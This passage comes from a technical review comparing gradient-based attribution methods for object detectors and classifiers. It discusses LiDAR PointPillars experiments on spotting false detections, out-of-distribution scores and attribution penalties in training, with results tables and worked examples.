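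*EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) compares methods on five detection transformers. Its own method uses no gradients. It takes the attention weights each query uses to collect information from the image and combines these maps across the decoder's layers. The gradient methods are Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and ODAM, all applied to the last stage of the backbone (the feature extractor) rather than to pixels. The first number in each cell is the deletion score for the class, where lower is better, and the second is the share of the map inside the object's box.

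| Detector, on COCO | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | ODAM | EIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 0.97, 11% | 0.92, 13% | 0.77, 26% | 0.73, 77% |
| Conditional DETR | 0.34, 13% | 0.32, 15% | 0.29, 35% | 0.30, 80% |
| DAB-DETR | 0.20, 14% | 0.19, 15% | 0.17, 32% | 0.18, 81% |
| Deformable DETR | 0.46, 13% | 0.43, 14% | 0.33, 30% | 0.32, 92% |
| DINO | 0.49, 14% | 0.45, 15% | 0.32, 35% | 0.32, 76% |

Grad-CAM does poorly because it averages the gradients over the whole image before multiplying them by the activations, so its map highlights the same features wherever they occur, including on other objects of the same class. ODAM multiplies each activation by a smoothed gradient from the same location, which is similar to gradient × input at a hidden layer. On all five detectors, ODAM had a lower deletion score than both forms of Grad-CAM, and its share inside the box was at least about twice theirs.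 It took at most about a quarter of a second per object, while D-RISE took 18 to 56 seconds.

ODAM and EIVE have similar deletion scores, although EIVE's share inside the box is two to three times as large. A high share is thus poor evidence that a map captures more of what the detector relies on. Using EIVE's maps as features would also lose information, because the method rescales each finished map to the range 0 to 1.

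The comparison covers only correct detections, with a class score and an IoU both above 0.5. It also uses the annotated box and class to select the query to explain. In deployment, a program would have to use the predicted box instead. It would also need maps for false detections, and these scores provide no evidence about those maps.

*PhaseWin* belongs to a group of methods that search for the most important regions by running the model repeatedly. An ordinary greedy search adds one region at a time and tries all the remaining ones at every step, so 50 regions require 1,275 comparisons. PhaseWin drops unpromising regions early, which makes the number of runs grow in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. If $G(X)$ is the detection score when only the regions in $X$ are visible and $U$ is the set of all regions, the search looks for sets with a high value of

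$$F(X) = G(X) + G(U) - G(U \setminus X).$$

A set of regions scores well if it is enough to recover the detection and the detection fails without it. In tests that included Grounding DINO and Florence-2, two models that locate objects from text descriptions, the paper reports that its method nearly matches the quality of greedy search and outperforms every method that does not use greedy search. The search optimises almost the same quantities that insertion and deletion tests measure, so an advantage on those tests is expected. It also outputs only an ordering of regions, without amounts that a downstream model could compare between detections.

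### The missing tests of gradient × input

*DExT*, the sanity checks, BSED and the detector experiment of Tran and colleagues all leave out gradient × input, and the gradient methods in EIVE's comparison work on a hidden layer. IG's last place in *DExT* therefore does not support using gradient × input, which may suffer from the same pixel noise or more. ODAM's good results do not support it either, because ODAM works on the last stage of a backbone, which is much closer to the output than the pixels are. On classifiers, both gradient × input and IG improved steadily at deeper layers.

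The theorem that makes gradient × input equal to IG does not fill this gap, because standard detectors do not meet its conditions. The formula for a box edge also contains an exponential and the anchor's position, neither of which scales in proportion to the input, so the two methods can differ on a box edge even if the rest of the detector has no biases.

A direct comparison would not be difficult. For a fixed slot and class, a developer can compute both maps from the same logit, add up each map inside and outside the box, and record the completeness gap. The test set would have to contain false detections as well as correct ones to show how reliable the attributions are as features.

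## Attribution scores as features for spotting false detections

The experiment by Gu and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison on detectors because it tests attributions on both false and correct detections. They presented it in 2021 at a NeurIPS workshop on using explanations for debugging. They compared IG with the plain gradient and did not test gradient × input, but one of their results concerns multiplication by the input, which is a step in both IG and gradient × input.

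### From laser points to a grid of features

A LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points, each with three coordinates and a reflectance. The number of points and their positions change with every scan, so there is no fixed list of input values to attribute the output to. PointPillars, the detector in the experiment, first turns the cloud into a grid. Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *PointPillars*:

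1. Divide the ground into square cells, 0.16 m wide on the KITTI driving dataset. The column of space above a cell is a pillar, and every point belongs to one pillar.
2. Extend each point's four values to nine by adding its distances from the mean of the points in its pillar and its offsets from the pillar's centre.
3. Pass each point through a linear layer, batch normalisation and a ReLU, which gives it 64 values.
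4. For each of these 64 channels, keep the largest value among the pillar's points.
5. Write the 64 results into the pillar's cell, and leave cells without points at zero.

The finished grid is called a pseudo-image because a convolutional network can process it like a photograph taken from above. The network uses it to predict boxes for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The values in the pseudo-image come out of a ReLU, so none are negative, and most are zero. For cars, Lang and colleagues use an area of 70.4 by 80 m, or 220,000 cells, and a typical scan puts points in only 6,000 to 9,000 of them. About 97% of the cells therefore hold zero vectors, and *SPADE* (2023), a hardware design for detectors of this kind, is built around the same figure.

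Gu and colleagues attribute the output to the cells of the pseudo-image, not to the laser points. IG's usual baseline of zero has a clear meaning here, because a pseudo-image of zeros is a scene where the laser hit nothing. The attributions do not show which points mattered, and some points may never reach the grid. Lang and colleagues keep at most 100 points per pillar. *GeoPillars* (2026), a newer detector of the same type, keeps only the first eight and loses 46.6% of the points in range.

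### Four scores for each box

Each predicted box gets an attribution map for its predicted class. The summed score is the share of attribution inside the box, and the counted score is the share of cells above the 0.1 threshold that lie inside it. Each score has a positive and a negative version, making four per box.

The summed and counted scores can differ widely. Suppose four cells inside the box have 0.5 each, one cell outside has 6, and all the others have 0. The summed score is 2/8, or 0.25, and the counted score is 4/5, or 0.8.

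Gu and colleagues enlarge each box by 0.2 m on every side because cells at an object's edge often fall just outside the box. This increases the area of small boxes proportionally more. With the standard sizes that Lang and colleagues give, a pedestrian's box grows to 2.5 times its original area and a car's box to 1.4 times, so a pedestrian's score includes proportionally more of the surroundings.

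### What the experiment compared

Gu and colleagues trained three PointPillars models on 3,712 KITTI frames and computed the scores on 3,769 others. Each model predicted about 67,000 boxes, or 18 per frame. They trained a fourth model on a fifth of Waymo, a larger driving dataset, and scored 94,000 of its boxes from 800 frames.

They compared the attribution scores with three features that take almost no extra computation: the box's distance from the sensor, the number of laser points inside it, and the class score, which is the detector's confidence in the predicted class.

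*FFAM* (2024), which introduces another attribution method for LiDAR detectors, gives KITTI's IoU thresholds for a true detection as 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. If a box has the right size but is shifted by $s$ along a side of length $w$, its IoU is $(w-s)/(w+s)$. A pedestrian's box 0.6 m wide therefore counts as false once it is more than 0.2 m off to the side, even though it is on a real person. A shift of 0.2 m is little more than one cell and no more than the margin, so a concentration score can hardly detect the error. A car's box 3.9 m long can be up to 0.69 m off along its length before it counts as false.

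*FFAM* also found that the average maps of false and true detections look similar, and suggests that the detector reports a false object because it found a similar pattern. The false detections had about a third of the point density of the true ones, which helps explain why a simple point count is informative.

### Results on KITTI

The table gives the AUPR with true detections as the positive class, averaged over the three models. For each attribution method, it shows the best of the four scores.

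| Predicted class | Chance | Point count | Best IG score | Best plain-gradient score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.391 | 0.666 | 0.749 | 0.836 | 0.948 |
| Pedestrian | 0.071 | 0.250 | 0.190 | 0.572 | 0.759 |
| Cyclist | 0.083 | 0.203 | 0.270 | 0.554 | 0.829 |
| All | 0.232 | 0.464 | 0.653 | 0.794 | 0.926 |

For pedestrians, integrated gradients (IG) did worse than a count of the laser points, while the plain gradient more than doubled the count's AUPR. Picking the best of the four plain-gradient scores hardly affects this comparison, since even the worst reached 0.518. The class score, which the detector already outputs, did better than everything else in every row.

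The row for all classes is harder to interpret because cars have larger boxes than pedestrians and car detections are more often true. A feature that measured only box size would probably do fairly well there.

Gu and colleagues emphasise improvements of more than 100% over the point count, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the measure. For pedestrians, AUPR rises by 129%, from 0.250 to 0.572, while AUROC rises only from 0.832 to 0.894. With false detections as the positive class, which is closer to the task of spotting them, AUPR is 0.929 at chance, 0.973 for IG, 0.984 for the point count, 0.990 for the plain gradient and 0.996 for the class score.

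Cars look like an exception in favour of IG. Averaged over the four scores, its AUROC was 0.843, against 0.784 for the plain gradient. The individual scores show where this comes from:

| AUROC for cars | Positive, summed | Positive, counted | Negative, summed | Negative, counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.837 | 0.857 | 0.822 | 0.857 |
| Plain gradient | 0.708 | 0.861 | 0.698 | 0.869 |

The plain gradient performed worse only when the values were summed. Extreme cells are a plausible cause, because they affect a sum far more than a count. Counting cells is therefore the better choice for the plain gradient on such a detector, while for IG the choice matters less. IG was also slightly better with false cars as the positive class, at 0.905 against 0.897.

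The sign of the attributions seems to matter little. For the plain gradient, counting negative cells gave an AUPR of 0.572 for pedestrians, and counting positive cells gave 0.557. If positive cells supported the detection and negative cells opposed it, their locations should differ more. The scores are likely similar because each cell has 64 channels. Almost any cell to which the detector is sensitive will have both positive and negative gradients, so both scores count many of the same cells. They probably measure where the detector is sensitive and give little information about which cells support the detection.

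### Results on Waymo

On Waymo, the plain gradient again did better than IG. The table shows AUPR for both choices of positive class.

| Predicted class | Positive class | Chance | Point count | Best IG score | Best plain-gradient score | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | True | 0.377 | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.827 | 0.973 |
| Vehicle | False | 0.623 | 0.873 | 0.892 | 0.893 | 0.987 |
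| Pedestrian | True | 0.176 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.340 | 0.829 |
| Pedestrian | False | 0.824 | 0.925 | 0.846 | 0.889 | 0.979 |
| Cyclist | True | 0.051 | 0.113 | 0.111 | 0.394 | 0.791 |
| Cyclist | False | 0.950 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.999 |

The point count beat all eight attribution scores at spotting false pedestrians but was worse than chance at finding true ones. Boxes with very few points are usually false, but many of the boxes with the most points must also be false, and those rank first when the point count is used to find true pedestrians. The plain gradient's AUPR of 0.340 for true pedestrians is 93% above chance and 131% above the point count, so the larger figure is partly due to the point count's poor performance.

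The coarser grid may have contributed to the poor results for pedestrians. A Waymo cell is 0.33 m wide, so an enlarged pedestrian box of the standard KITTI size covers about 11 cells, compared with 47 on KITTI. The Waymo results also come from a single model, so they don't show how much the numbers would vary after retraining.

### One threshold for two scales

The cut-off is 0.1 for both IG's amounts and the plain gradient's rates, which can greatly affect the scores. If another method produced the toy map's pattern at a tenth of the scale, the four cells inside the box would each have a value of 0.05 and fall below the cut-off, while the outlier, at 0.6, would stay above it. Both scores would then be 0 instead of 0.25 and 0.8. If every cell fell below the cut-off, the score would be zero divided by zero, and the program would need a rule for that case.

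The size of the plain gradient also depends on the scale of the pseudo-image's values, which is set during training. Suppose all values in the pseudo-image were ten times as large and the next layer's weights a tenth as large. The detector would produce the same boxes, but its plain gradients would be a tenth as large. IG from zero and gradient × input would stay the same, because the larger input cancels the smaller gradient. A fixed threshold should therefore transfer between detectors more easily with either of these methods than with the plain gradient. Gu and colleagues used one threshold for all their models, but they report only averages for KITTI, so it is unclear how much the three models differed.

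The cut-off is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to a sum over channels. If half of the 64 channels have positive attributions, an average of 0.003 per channel is enough to pass.

In the software that Gu and colleagues used, PointPillars passes each class's logit through a sigmoid to get the class score $p$. The paper also doesn't specify whether the attributions are for the logit or the class score. For the class score, the plain gradient would contain the factor $p(1-p)$, so the number of cells above 0.1 would depend on the detector's confidence. Some of the information in the attribution scores could then be a distorted copy of the confidence.

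A fairer comparison would choose each method's threshold on separate frames, for instance so that every method keeps the same proportion of cells. If the plain gradient still performed better over a range of such thresholds, its advantage would not be due to scale.

### Multiplying by the input on a sparse grid

To find out why IG did worse, Gu and colleagues removed its final multiplication, which leaves the average gradient along the line. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation lists the multiplication as an option that is on by default, so users can make the same change with one setting. The table gives averages over the four scores and three KITTI models.

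| Measure | Predicted class | IG | IG without multiplication | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPR | Car | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.721 |
| AUPR | Pedestrian | 0.149 | 0.321 | 0.547 |
| AUPR | Cyclist | 0.243 | 0.282 | 0.490 |
| AUROC | Car | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.784 |
| AUROC | Pedestrian | 0.693 | 0.848 | 0.882 |
| AUROC | Cyclist | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.831 |

The change more than doubled AUPR for pedestrians, but made both measures worse for cars.

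Gu and colleagues explain the improvement by how the scores are distributed. Most cells outside a box are empty, so multiplying by the input sets their attributions to zero and leaves nonzero attributions mostly in or near the box. IG's counted scores were spread from 0 to 1 for both true and false detections, while the plain gradient gave almost all false detections a counted score below 0.2.

In this invented example, every cell listed has a gradient of 0.5 everywhere on the line from zero, and every occupied cell contains a single value of 1.

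| | False detection | True detection |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied cells inside the box | 3 | 20 |
| Occupied cells outside | 1 | 5 |
| Empty cells outside | 96 | 75 |
| Counted score, plain gradient | 3/100 = 0.03 | 20/100 = 0.20 |
| Counted score, IG | 3/4 = 0.75 | 20/25 = 0.80 |

The plain gradient separates the two detections clearly. After the multiplication only the occupied cells count, and the scores are nearly equal.

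The multiplication also removes evidence that comes from empty cells. A laser mostly hits the outside of a car, so the middle of the car's box is often empty, and a detector can learn to use that as evidence of a car. Suppose its score for a car is $x_{\text{edge}} - x_{\text{middle}}$, with 1 in the edge cell and 0 in the middle cell. The plain gradient is $(1, -1)$, which shows that points in the middle would lower the score. IG with a zero baseline gives $(1, 0)$. This correctly describes each cell's contribution relative to an empty scene, since the middle cell is empty in both. But a downstream model that receives only the IG values cannot learn that the detector's score depends on the middle cell.

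Gu and colleagues mention in their explanation that cars are hollow, whereas pedestrians' boxes are usually full of points. If the hollow middle were the main reason, removing the multiplication should have helped cars most, but it hurt them and helped pedestrians most. The empty cells around the box are therefore a better explanation than those inside it, at least for pedestrians.

The ablation also changes the scale of the values. Without the multiplication, IG values are rates, and this alone can change which cells pass the cut-off of 0.1. A cleaner test would start from the plain-gradient maps and set only the empty cells to zero. If AUPR for pedestrians then fell from 0.547 to near IG's 0.149, the empty cells would be the cause of IG's lower score.

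Even if the results are taken at face value, the multiplication accounts for only part of the AUPR gap between IG and the plain gradient. Removing it closed 43% of the gap for pedestrians and 16% for cyclists. The two methods still differ because IG averages the gradient along a line, while the plain gradient is taken at the actual scene. The points on the line are pseudo-images in which every feature is scaled down by the same factor. Real scans probably never look like that, so the gradients there may reflect how the detector reacts to unfamiliar inputs. This could explain the rest of the gap, but the experiment does not test it.

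### What this suggests about gradient × input

Gradient × input combines the multiplication in IG with the local gradient that the plain gradient uses. The averages for pedestrians can be arranged to show the missing combination:

| AUPR for pedestrians | Gradient at the input | Gradient averaged along the line |
|---|---|---|
| Without multiplication | 0.547 (plain gradient) | 0.321 (modified IG) |
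| Multiplied by the input | Not tested (gradient × input) | 0.149 (IG) |

Gradient × input is zero in every empty cell, whatever the detector has learned. This suggests that its scores would suffer as IG's did, but that has not been tested. If multiplying by the input lowered AUPR by the same amount as it did for IG, gradient × input would reach about 0.375, or about 0.25 if it lowered AUPR by the same proportion, which is no better than counting laser points. Both figures are rough estimates because the two steps may well interact.

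The concern applies mainly to inputs where many values are exactly zero and the zeros carry information. Few values in a photograph are exactly zero after the usual preprocessing, so the loss would be much smaller there. For a sparse grid, a nonzero baseline would give the empty cells a nonzero factor in both methods, but someone would have to decide what that baseline represents.

### Adding the scores to the class score

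Because the class score did better than every attribution score, the attributions are only worth computing if they add information that the class score lacks. Gu and colleagues tested this on KITTI with a small neural network that takes the class score and the four plain-gradient scores and predicts whether a detection is true. Its hidden layer has three neurons, for a total of 18 weights plus biases. They trained separate networks for each class, and for boxes with fewer than 100 laser points and boxes with at least 100. The table gives the AUPR with true detections as the positive class.

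| Predicted class | Laser points | Class score alone | With the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Under 100 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Car | 100 or more | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pedestrian | Under 100 | 0.492 | 0.540 |
| Pedestrian | 100 or more | 0.911 | 0.920 |
| Cyclist | Under 100 | 0.765 | 0.779 |
| Cyclist | 100 or more | 0.947 | 0.946 |

The clearest gain was for pedestrians with few points, the group in which the class score was weakest. Their AUROC rose from 0.932 to 0.944. With false detections as the positive class, AUPR was 0.997 with and without the attribution scores, so the benefit is in ranking the true pedestrians higher.

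The evaluation has a flaw that could inflate these gains. Gu and colleagues duplicated every record four times and only then divided the data into five parts for cross-validation, in which each part in turn serves as the test set for a network trained on the rest. Copies of one record can therefore fall on both sides of the split. With four copies and a random division, a test record has at least one copy in the training data with a probability of

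$$1 - 0.2^3 = 99.2\%.$$

There would be almost no overlap if the software kept the copies of a record together and cut the data into consecutive blocks, but the paper does not describe such a precaution. The damage is probably limited either way, because a network with 18 weights cannot memorise thousands of boxes and Gu and colleagues added random noise to the training copies.

Removing the duplicates would not make the records independent, because several boxes often come from the same frame and may even cover the same object. The safe procedure is to keep all boxes from one drive on the same side of the split.

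A more serious problem is that the network with attributions was never compared with one that received the class score together with the point count, distance and box size. Any of these additions might help with pedestrians who have few points, and none requires a backward pass. The rise from 0.492 to 0.540 therefore shows that the class score leaves out something useful, but not that attributions are needed to supply it. The results also include no measure of spread, so changes of 0.001 or 0.002 are impossible to interpret.

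### Later work

In a January 2022 master's thesis, Gu extends the project to training and reports that loss terms that use the concentration scores, or penalise differences between neighbouring attributions, can improve a detector if they are applied to the right subset of predictions. The thesis does not retest the scores as features for spotting false detections, and there appears to be no published replication as of October 2026.

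In the closest later experiment, *LMD*, Riedlinger, Schubert and colleagues (2023) also separate true from false boxes on PointPillars but without attributions, which provides the kind of control that was missing. They compute 90 features from the detector's output and the laser points, including the box's position, size, score and point count, the reflectance of its points, and statistics about the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression removed. An ensemble of decision trees combines the features. They trained it on 1,997 KITTI frames and tested it on 1,772 others, split by scene.

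| AUROC, PointPillars | Score alone | Score, class, position and size | All 90 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.959 |
| nuScenes | 0.813 | 0.900 | 0.928 |

These values are not directly comparable with those of Gu and colleagues, because Riedlinger and colleagues count a box of any class as true if its IoU, measured from above, is at least 0.5. They still show how much features that need little computation can achieve. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the box's class, position and size alone closed most of the gap. In another test on that dataset, with a different detector, five well-chosen features did almost as well as all 90.

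Attributions have to improve on such a model to justify the computation they require. With 18 boxes per frame, the plain gradient needs 18 backward passes, and IG with Captum's default of 50 steps needs 900. Riedlinger and colleagues cite their earlier work on camera detectors, which used gradients with respect to the network's weights, but the 90 features in *LMD* include no gradients. Adding the four concentration scores to those features and testing on separate scenes would show directly whether attributions improve the model.

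Any such test also depends on the annotations. Riedlinger and colleagues checked the 100 supposedly false nuScenes detections that their model rated highest and found annotation errors, such as unlabelled objects, in 43 of them, compared with 3 in a random sample of 100. Because the errors are concentrated among the highest-rated detections, a feature that correctly gives a high score to a real but unlabelled pedestrian is counted as wrong near the top of the ranking, where each mistake lowers AUPR most.

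## Other uses of attributions as numbers

The concentration scores reduce an attribution map to a few features that help judge a detection. Other researchers have judged predictions with different summaries of gradients and attributions. Still others include attributions in a training loss, where they change the network. Few of these experiments were designed to compare gradient × input with IG, but several depend on properties that differ between the two methods.

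### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include ships and frogs, will assign one of those classes to a photograph of a house number, often with high confidence. Inputs that belong to none of the training classes are called out-of-distribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) observed in *GAIA* that attribution maps for such inputs look messy, and used the gradients behind the maps to build two scores for detecting them.

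Both scores use plain gradients with respect to the feature maps of hidden layers, not the pixels. The first, GAIA-Z, ignores the size of the gradients. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, it takes the gradient of the predicted class's logit and computes the share of positions where that gradient is not zero. The shares $\epsilon_{lk}$ from all layers and channels then give one number:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_{l,k} \epsilon_{lk}^2}.$$

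Suppose a layer has two channels with four positions each. A familiar image has nonzero gradients at one position in the first channel and two in the second, so its shares of nonzero positions are 0.25 and 0.5, and its score is 0.56. An unfamiliar image with nonzero gradients at three and four positions gets a higher score, 1.25, which marks it as suspicious.

Chen and colleagues justify the count by treating a zero gradient as a sign of zero importance, so almost every feature appears important when the network is confused. Their proof requires the gradient to stay zero throughout the analysis, which a zero at the input alone does not guarantee. GAIA-Z therefore counts irrelevant and saturated features together. This does not necessarily harm detection, because the count can separate familiar from unfamiliar images whatever causes the zeros.

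The second score, GAIA-A, does use the size of the gradients. For each channel, it takes the absolute value of an average gradient at the hidden layer and divides it by the square root of a similar average at the last feature map:

$$\epsilon_{lk} = \frac{|\text{average inner gradient}|}{\sqrt{|\text{average output gradient}|}}.$$

The inner gradient measures how the last feature map changes with the hidden layer. The output gradient measures how the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes changes with the last feature map. The averages of the two gradients change in opposite directions on unfamiliar images, so dividing one by the other makes the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images clearer.

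Neither score needs training, but using either one still requires a threshold. The benchmark sets it so that 95% of familiar images pass and reports the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, so lower is better. The table gives averages over five unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR and four for ImageNet. The last column shows the best of nine earlier methods, including confidence alone.

| Training data and network | Confidence alone | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best earlier method |
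|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 50.6% | 3.3% | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-40 | 46.3% | 18.0% | 18.8% | 37.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 29.1% | 69.0% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-40 | 81.3% | 38.6% | 36.3% | 66.1% |
| ImageNet, BiT-S | 77.0% | 52.9% | 37.4% | 32.2% |

The gains on CIFAR are large. In the first row, GAIA-Z lets through 88% fewer unfamiliar images than the best earlier method. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 23.10%, which is the difference in percentage points. On ImageNet, two methods that use hidden activations did better than either score, although Chen and colleagues object that the stronger one, ASH, needs careful tuning.

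The averages also obscure a poor result on TinyImageNet. With the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z mistook 87% of TinyImageNet images for familiar ones, compared with 77% for confidence alone, but it made that mistake with only 15% of house numbers. TinyImageNet shows everyday objects much like those in CIFAR, so the score may work best when the unfamiliar images look very different from the training data.

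These results are weak evidence about pixel attributions because they depend so much on the choice of layer. On CIFAR-10, GAIA-Z let through 6.4% of unfamiliar images when it used only the last of the network's four blocks, but 57.2% when it used only the first. On ImageNet, the first block gave an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing, and pixels are even further from the output. Ordinary attribution maps also use only the predicted class, and limiting GAIA-A to that class raised the share of unfamiliar images it let through on ImageNet from 37.4% to 71.0%.

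Chen and colleagues also report poorer performance on vision transformers, which they blame on position encodings. Another, simpler reason for GAIA-Z is probably that transformers often use GELU, whose slope is almost never exactly zero, so nearly every share would be close to 1 for every image.

The study does not test gradient × input or IG. Multiplying by the activations would set the value to zero wherever a neuron is off, as it did for empty cells in the laser grid. GAIA-Z would then partly count active neurons, which is a different measurement and might work better or worse.

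### Choosing which pixels to test

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, start from the idea that a sound prediction should survive small changes to the input. An image has far too many pixels to test every combination of changes, so they use attributions to decide which pixels to change:

1. Compute the IG attribution $A_j$ of each input value for the predicted class, for example with a baseline of zero.
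2. Turn the attributions into probabilities, $P_j = |A_j / x_j| \,/ \sum_k |A_k / x_k|$.
3. Make many copies of the input, resetting values to the baseline according to these probabilities.
4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original label.

If three features have ratios of 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If 85 of 100 copies keep their label, the confidence is 0.85.

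When the baseline is zero, dividing by $x_j$ in the second step undoes IG's final multiplication and leaves the average gradient along the line. Gu and colleagues obtained the same quantity by switching off the multiplication. The same division would turn gradient × input back into the plain gradient.

Jha and colleagues show that the ratio approximates the local sensitivity of the output if the network is close to linear. On the saturated model $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ratio is 0.5 while the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient would never select this feature. The ratio is the better guide here because the third step resets $x$ to 0, which changes the output.

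The division is undefined for pixels that are already zero, because the ratio is zero divided by zero. A program that uses the average gradient instead may select a black pixel and "reset" it to black. This leaves the pixel unchanged, so the copy keeps its label and the confidence rises without good reason. IG without the division would give such a pixel a probability of zero.

Anyone who implements the method must also decide how many pixels to change. The probabilities add up to 1, so applying them separately to each pixel would change only one pixel per copy on average. The demonstration images have many more pixels masked, those with the top 0.2% or 4% of attributions. In a 224 by 224 image, 0.2% is about 100 pixels.

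In that demonstration, the network still labels a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, correctly after the masking. When an attacker adds a small patch that changes the label to "banana", masking the top attributions often restores "yawl". *Self Improving Cyber Physical System*, a poster about the same metric, reports that masking 0.4% of attributions changed the label of nearly 80% of images with such patches. In a test on handwritten digits, the confidence fell along with accuracy as the digits were rotated by up to 50 degrees. Jha and colleagues also report low confidence on other unfamiliar data and under several kinds of attack.

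The confidence is measured from the network's behavior, not summed from attributions, so an attribution of 0.3 need not mean the same on every image. Bad attributions can still distort it, mostly by making a prediction look safer than it is, because resetting pixels that do not matter changes nothing. A useful control would reset the same number of pixels at random, or choose them with the plain gradient, which takes much less compute. Any version also requires extra runs on the copies.

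### Gradients with respect to the weights

*Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2023), the earlier work on camera detectors cited in *LMD*, also uses gradients to separate true from false detections. But Riedlinger and colleagues differentiate with respect to the network's weights. They treat a predicted box as if it were the correct answer, compute the training loss and measure how strongly this loss would change the weights. They call this the learning stress on the network.

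A classifier with two classes illustrates the calculation. Let the probability of the predicted class be $p = \sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Treating the prediction as correct gives the loss $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial w} = -(1 - p)\, x.$$

At $p = 0.99$ this gradient is 1% as long as $x$, and at $p = 0.6$ it is 40% as long. Less certain predictions therefore produce longer gradients. The gradient contains some of the same information as the confidence, but it also depends on the size of the network's activations.

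Each entry in these features describes how training would change one weight, not how much a pixel contributed to the detection. Because the features don't assign anything to the input, they aren't meant to be faithful attributions and only need to be useful for prediction. Completeness, baselines and the choice between gradient × input and IG are irrelevant to them.

Detectors need an extra step because the loss normally covers all boxes in an image, so using a single box as the correct answer would penalise every other detection. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore keep only the candidate boxes that have the same class as the chosen box, a sufficient score and enough overlap with it. They compute gradients for the last two layers of each branch and for each part of the loss, and summarise each gradient by its minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and two measures of length. For YOLOv3,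 a single-stage detector, this gives six gradients and 36 numbers per box. An ensemble of decision trees then uses these numbers to predict whether the box is a true detection.

The table compares these features with the detector's score and with MetaDetect, a set of features computed from the detector's output, including the boxes that non-maximum suppression would remove. All values are AUROC.

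| Detector | Dataset | Score | Output features | Weight gradients | Output features and weight gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 0.898 | 0.944 | 0.959 | 0.968 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 0.838 | 0.913 | 0.914 | 0.923 |
| RetinaNet | Pascal VOC | 0.875 | 0.896 | 0.916 | 0.930 |
| RetinaNet | COCO | 0.850 | 0.851 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Pascal VOC | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
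| Cascade R-CNN | COCO | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.948 |

The difference between the output-features column and the last column shows what gradients add to a model that already has the output features, a comparison that was not made for the concentration scores. Gradients added between 0.007 and 0.034. Cross-validation kept all boxes from one image together, which avoids the duplicate records that weaken the experiment of Gu and colleagues. Gradients helped more in predicting a box's IoU. For Faster R-CNN on Pascal VOC, they raised the share of variance explained by the second model from 48% to 64%.

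Riedlinger and colleagues also tested pedestrian detection on KITTI's camera images. When the system was allowed to miss about 100 of the 1,152 pedestrians, using the weight gradients gave nearly 100 fewer false detections than using the score alone. Combining the gradients with all the output-based features gave about 250 fewer.

The computation is modest because backpropagation stops at the last layers instead of continuing to the pixels. YOLOv3 processed 34.8 images per second with gradients from one layer and 43.5 without them, while an ensemble of five detectors processed 9.2. No result here shows that pixel attributions can outperform these last-layer gradients, which are a strong alternative and need fairly little computation.

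### How a penalty on attributions works

In training, the optimiser normally changes the weights to reduce the prediction error. An attribution penalty adds a second term:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda\, \Omega\big(A(x)\big).$$

$A(x)$ is the attribution map, $\Omega$ measures how far the map is from what the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, $\Omega$ can be the sum of squared attributions outside an object, which discourages the network from using the background. The penalty applies only during training, so the finished network doesn't need to compute attributions.

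In the model $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_2$ is a background pixel, the gradient × input attribution of $x_2$ is $w_2 x_2$. The penalty $(w_2 x_2)^2$ has the derivative $2 w_2 x_2^2$ with respect to $w_2$. At $w_2 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ this is 8, so the optimiser reduces $w_2$. At $x_2 = 0$ the derivative is zero and the penalty does not change $w_2$, but a penalty on the plain gradient, $w_2^2$, would still reduce it.

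Saturation is a more serious problem. If the response to a background pixel is saturated, a penalty on the plain gradient or gradient × input is zero, even when the output depends entirely on that pixel. Training could therefore lower the penalty by saturating the network's response to the background instead of making the network ignore it. IG can still be nonzero for a saturated pixel, so a penalty on IG can reduce that pixel's contribution.

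IG takes a lot of compute in this role. The optimiser must compute how every weight affects the attributions, which already contain gradients, so it has to differentiate a gradient. With 50 integration steps, it does this at 50 points each time it processes a training example.

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) measured how much a penalty on attributions slows the training of a small network that detects toxic comments. Training took 1 minute with the ordinary loss, 6 minutes with a penalty on 10-step IG and 30 minutes with 50 steps. They saved some computation by not sending the penalty's gradient back to the word embeddings.

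The penalty was meant to stop the network from treating words for social groups as toxic. A network trained without the penalty gave the sentence "I am gay" a toxicity of 0.915. The penalty was the square of the IG attribution of each word on a list of these identity words. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs on real Wikipedia comments and on artificial sentences that place different identity words in the same context.

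| Training method | Wikipedia comments | Artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.948 | 0.885 |
| More weight on comments with identity words | 0.953 | 0.850 |
| One token in place of all identity words | 0.904 | 0.930 |
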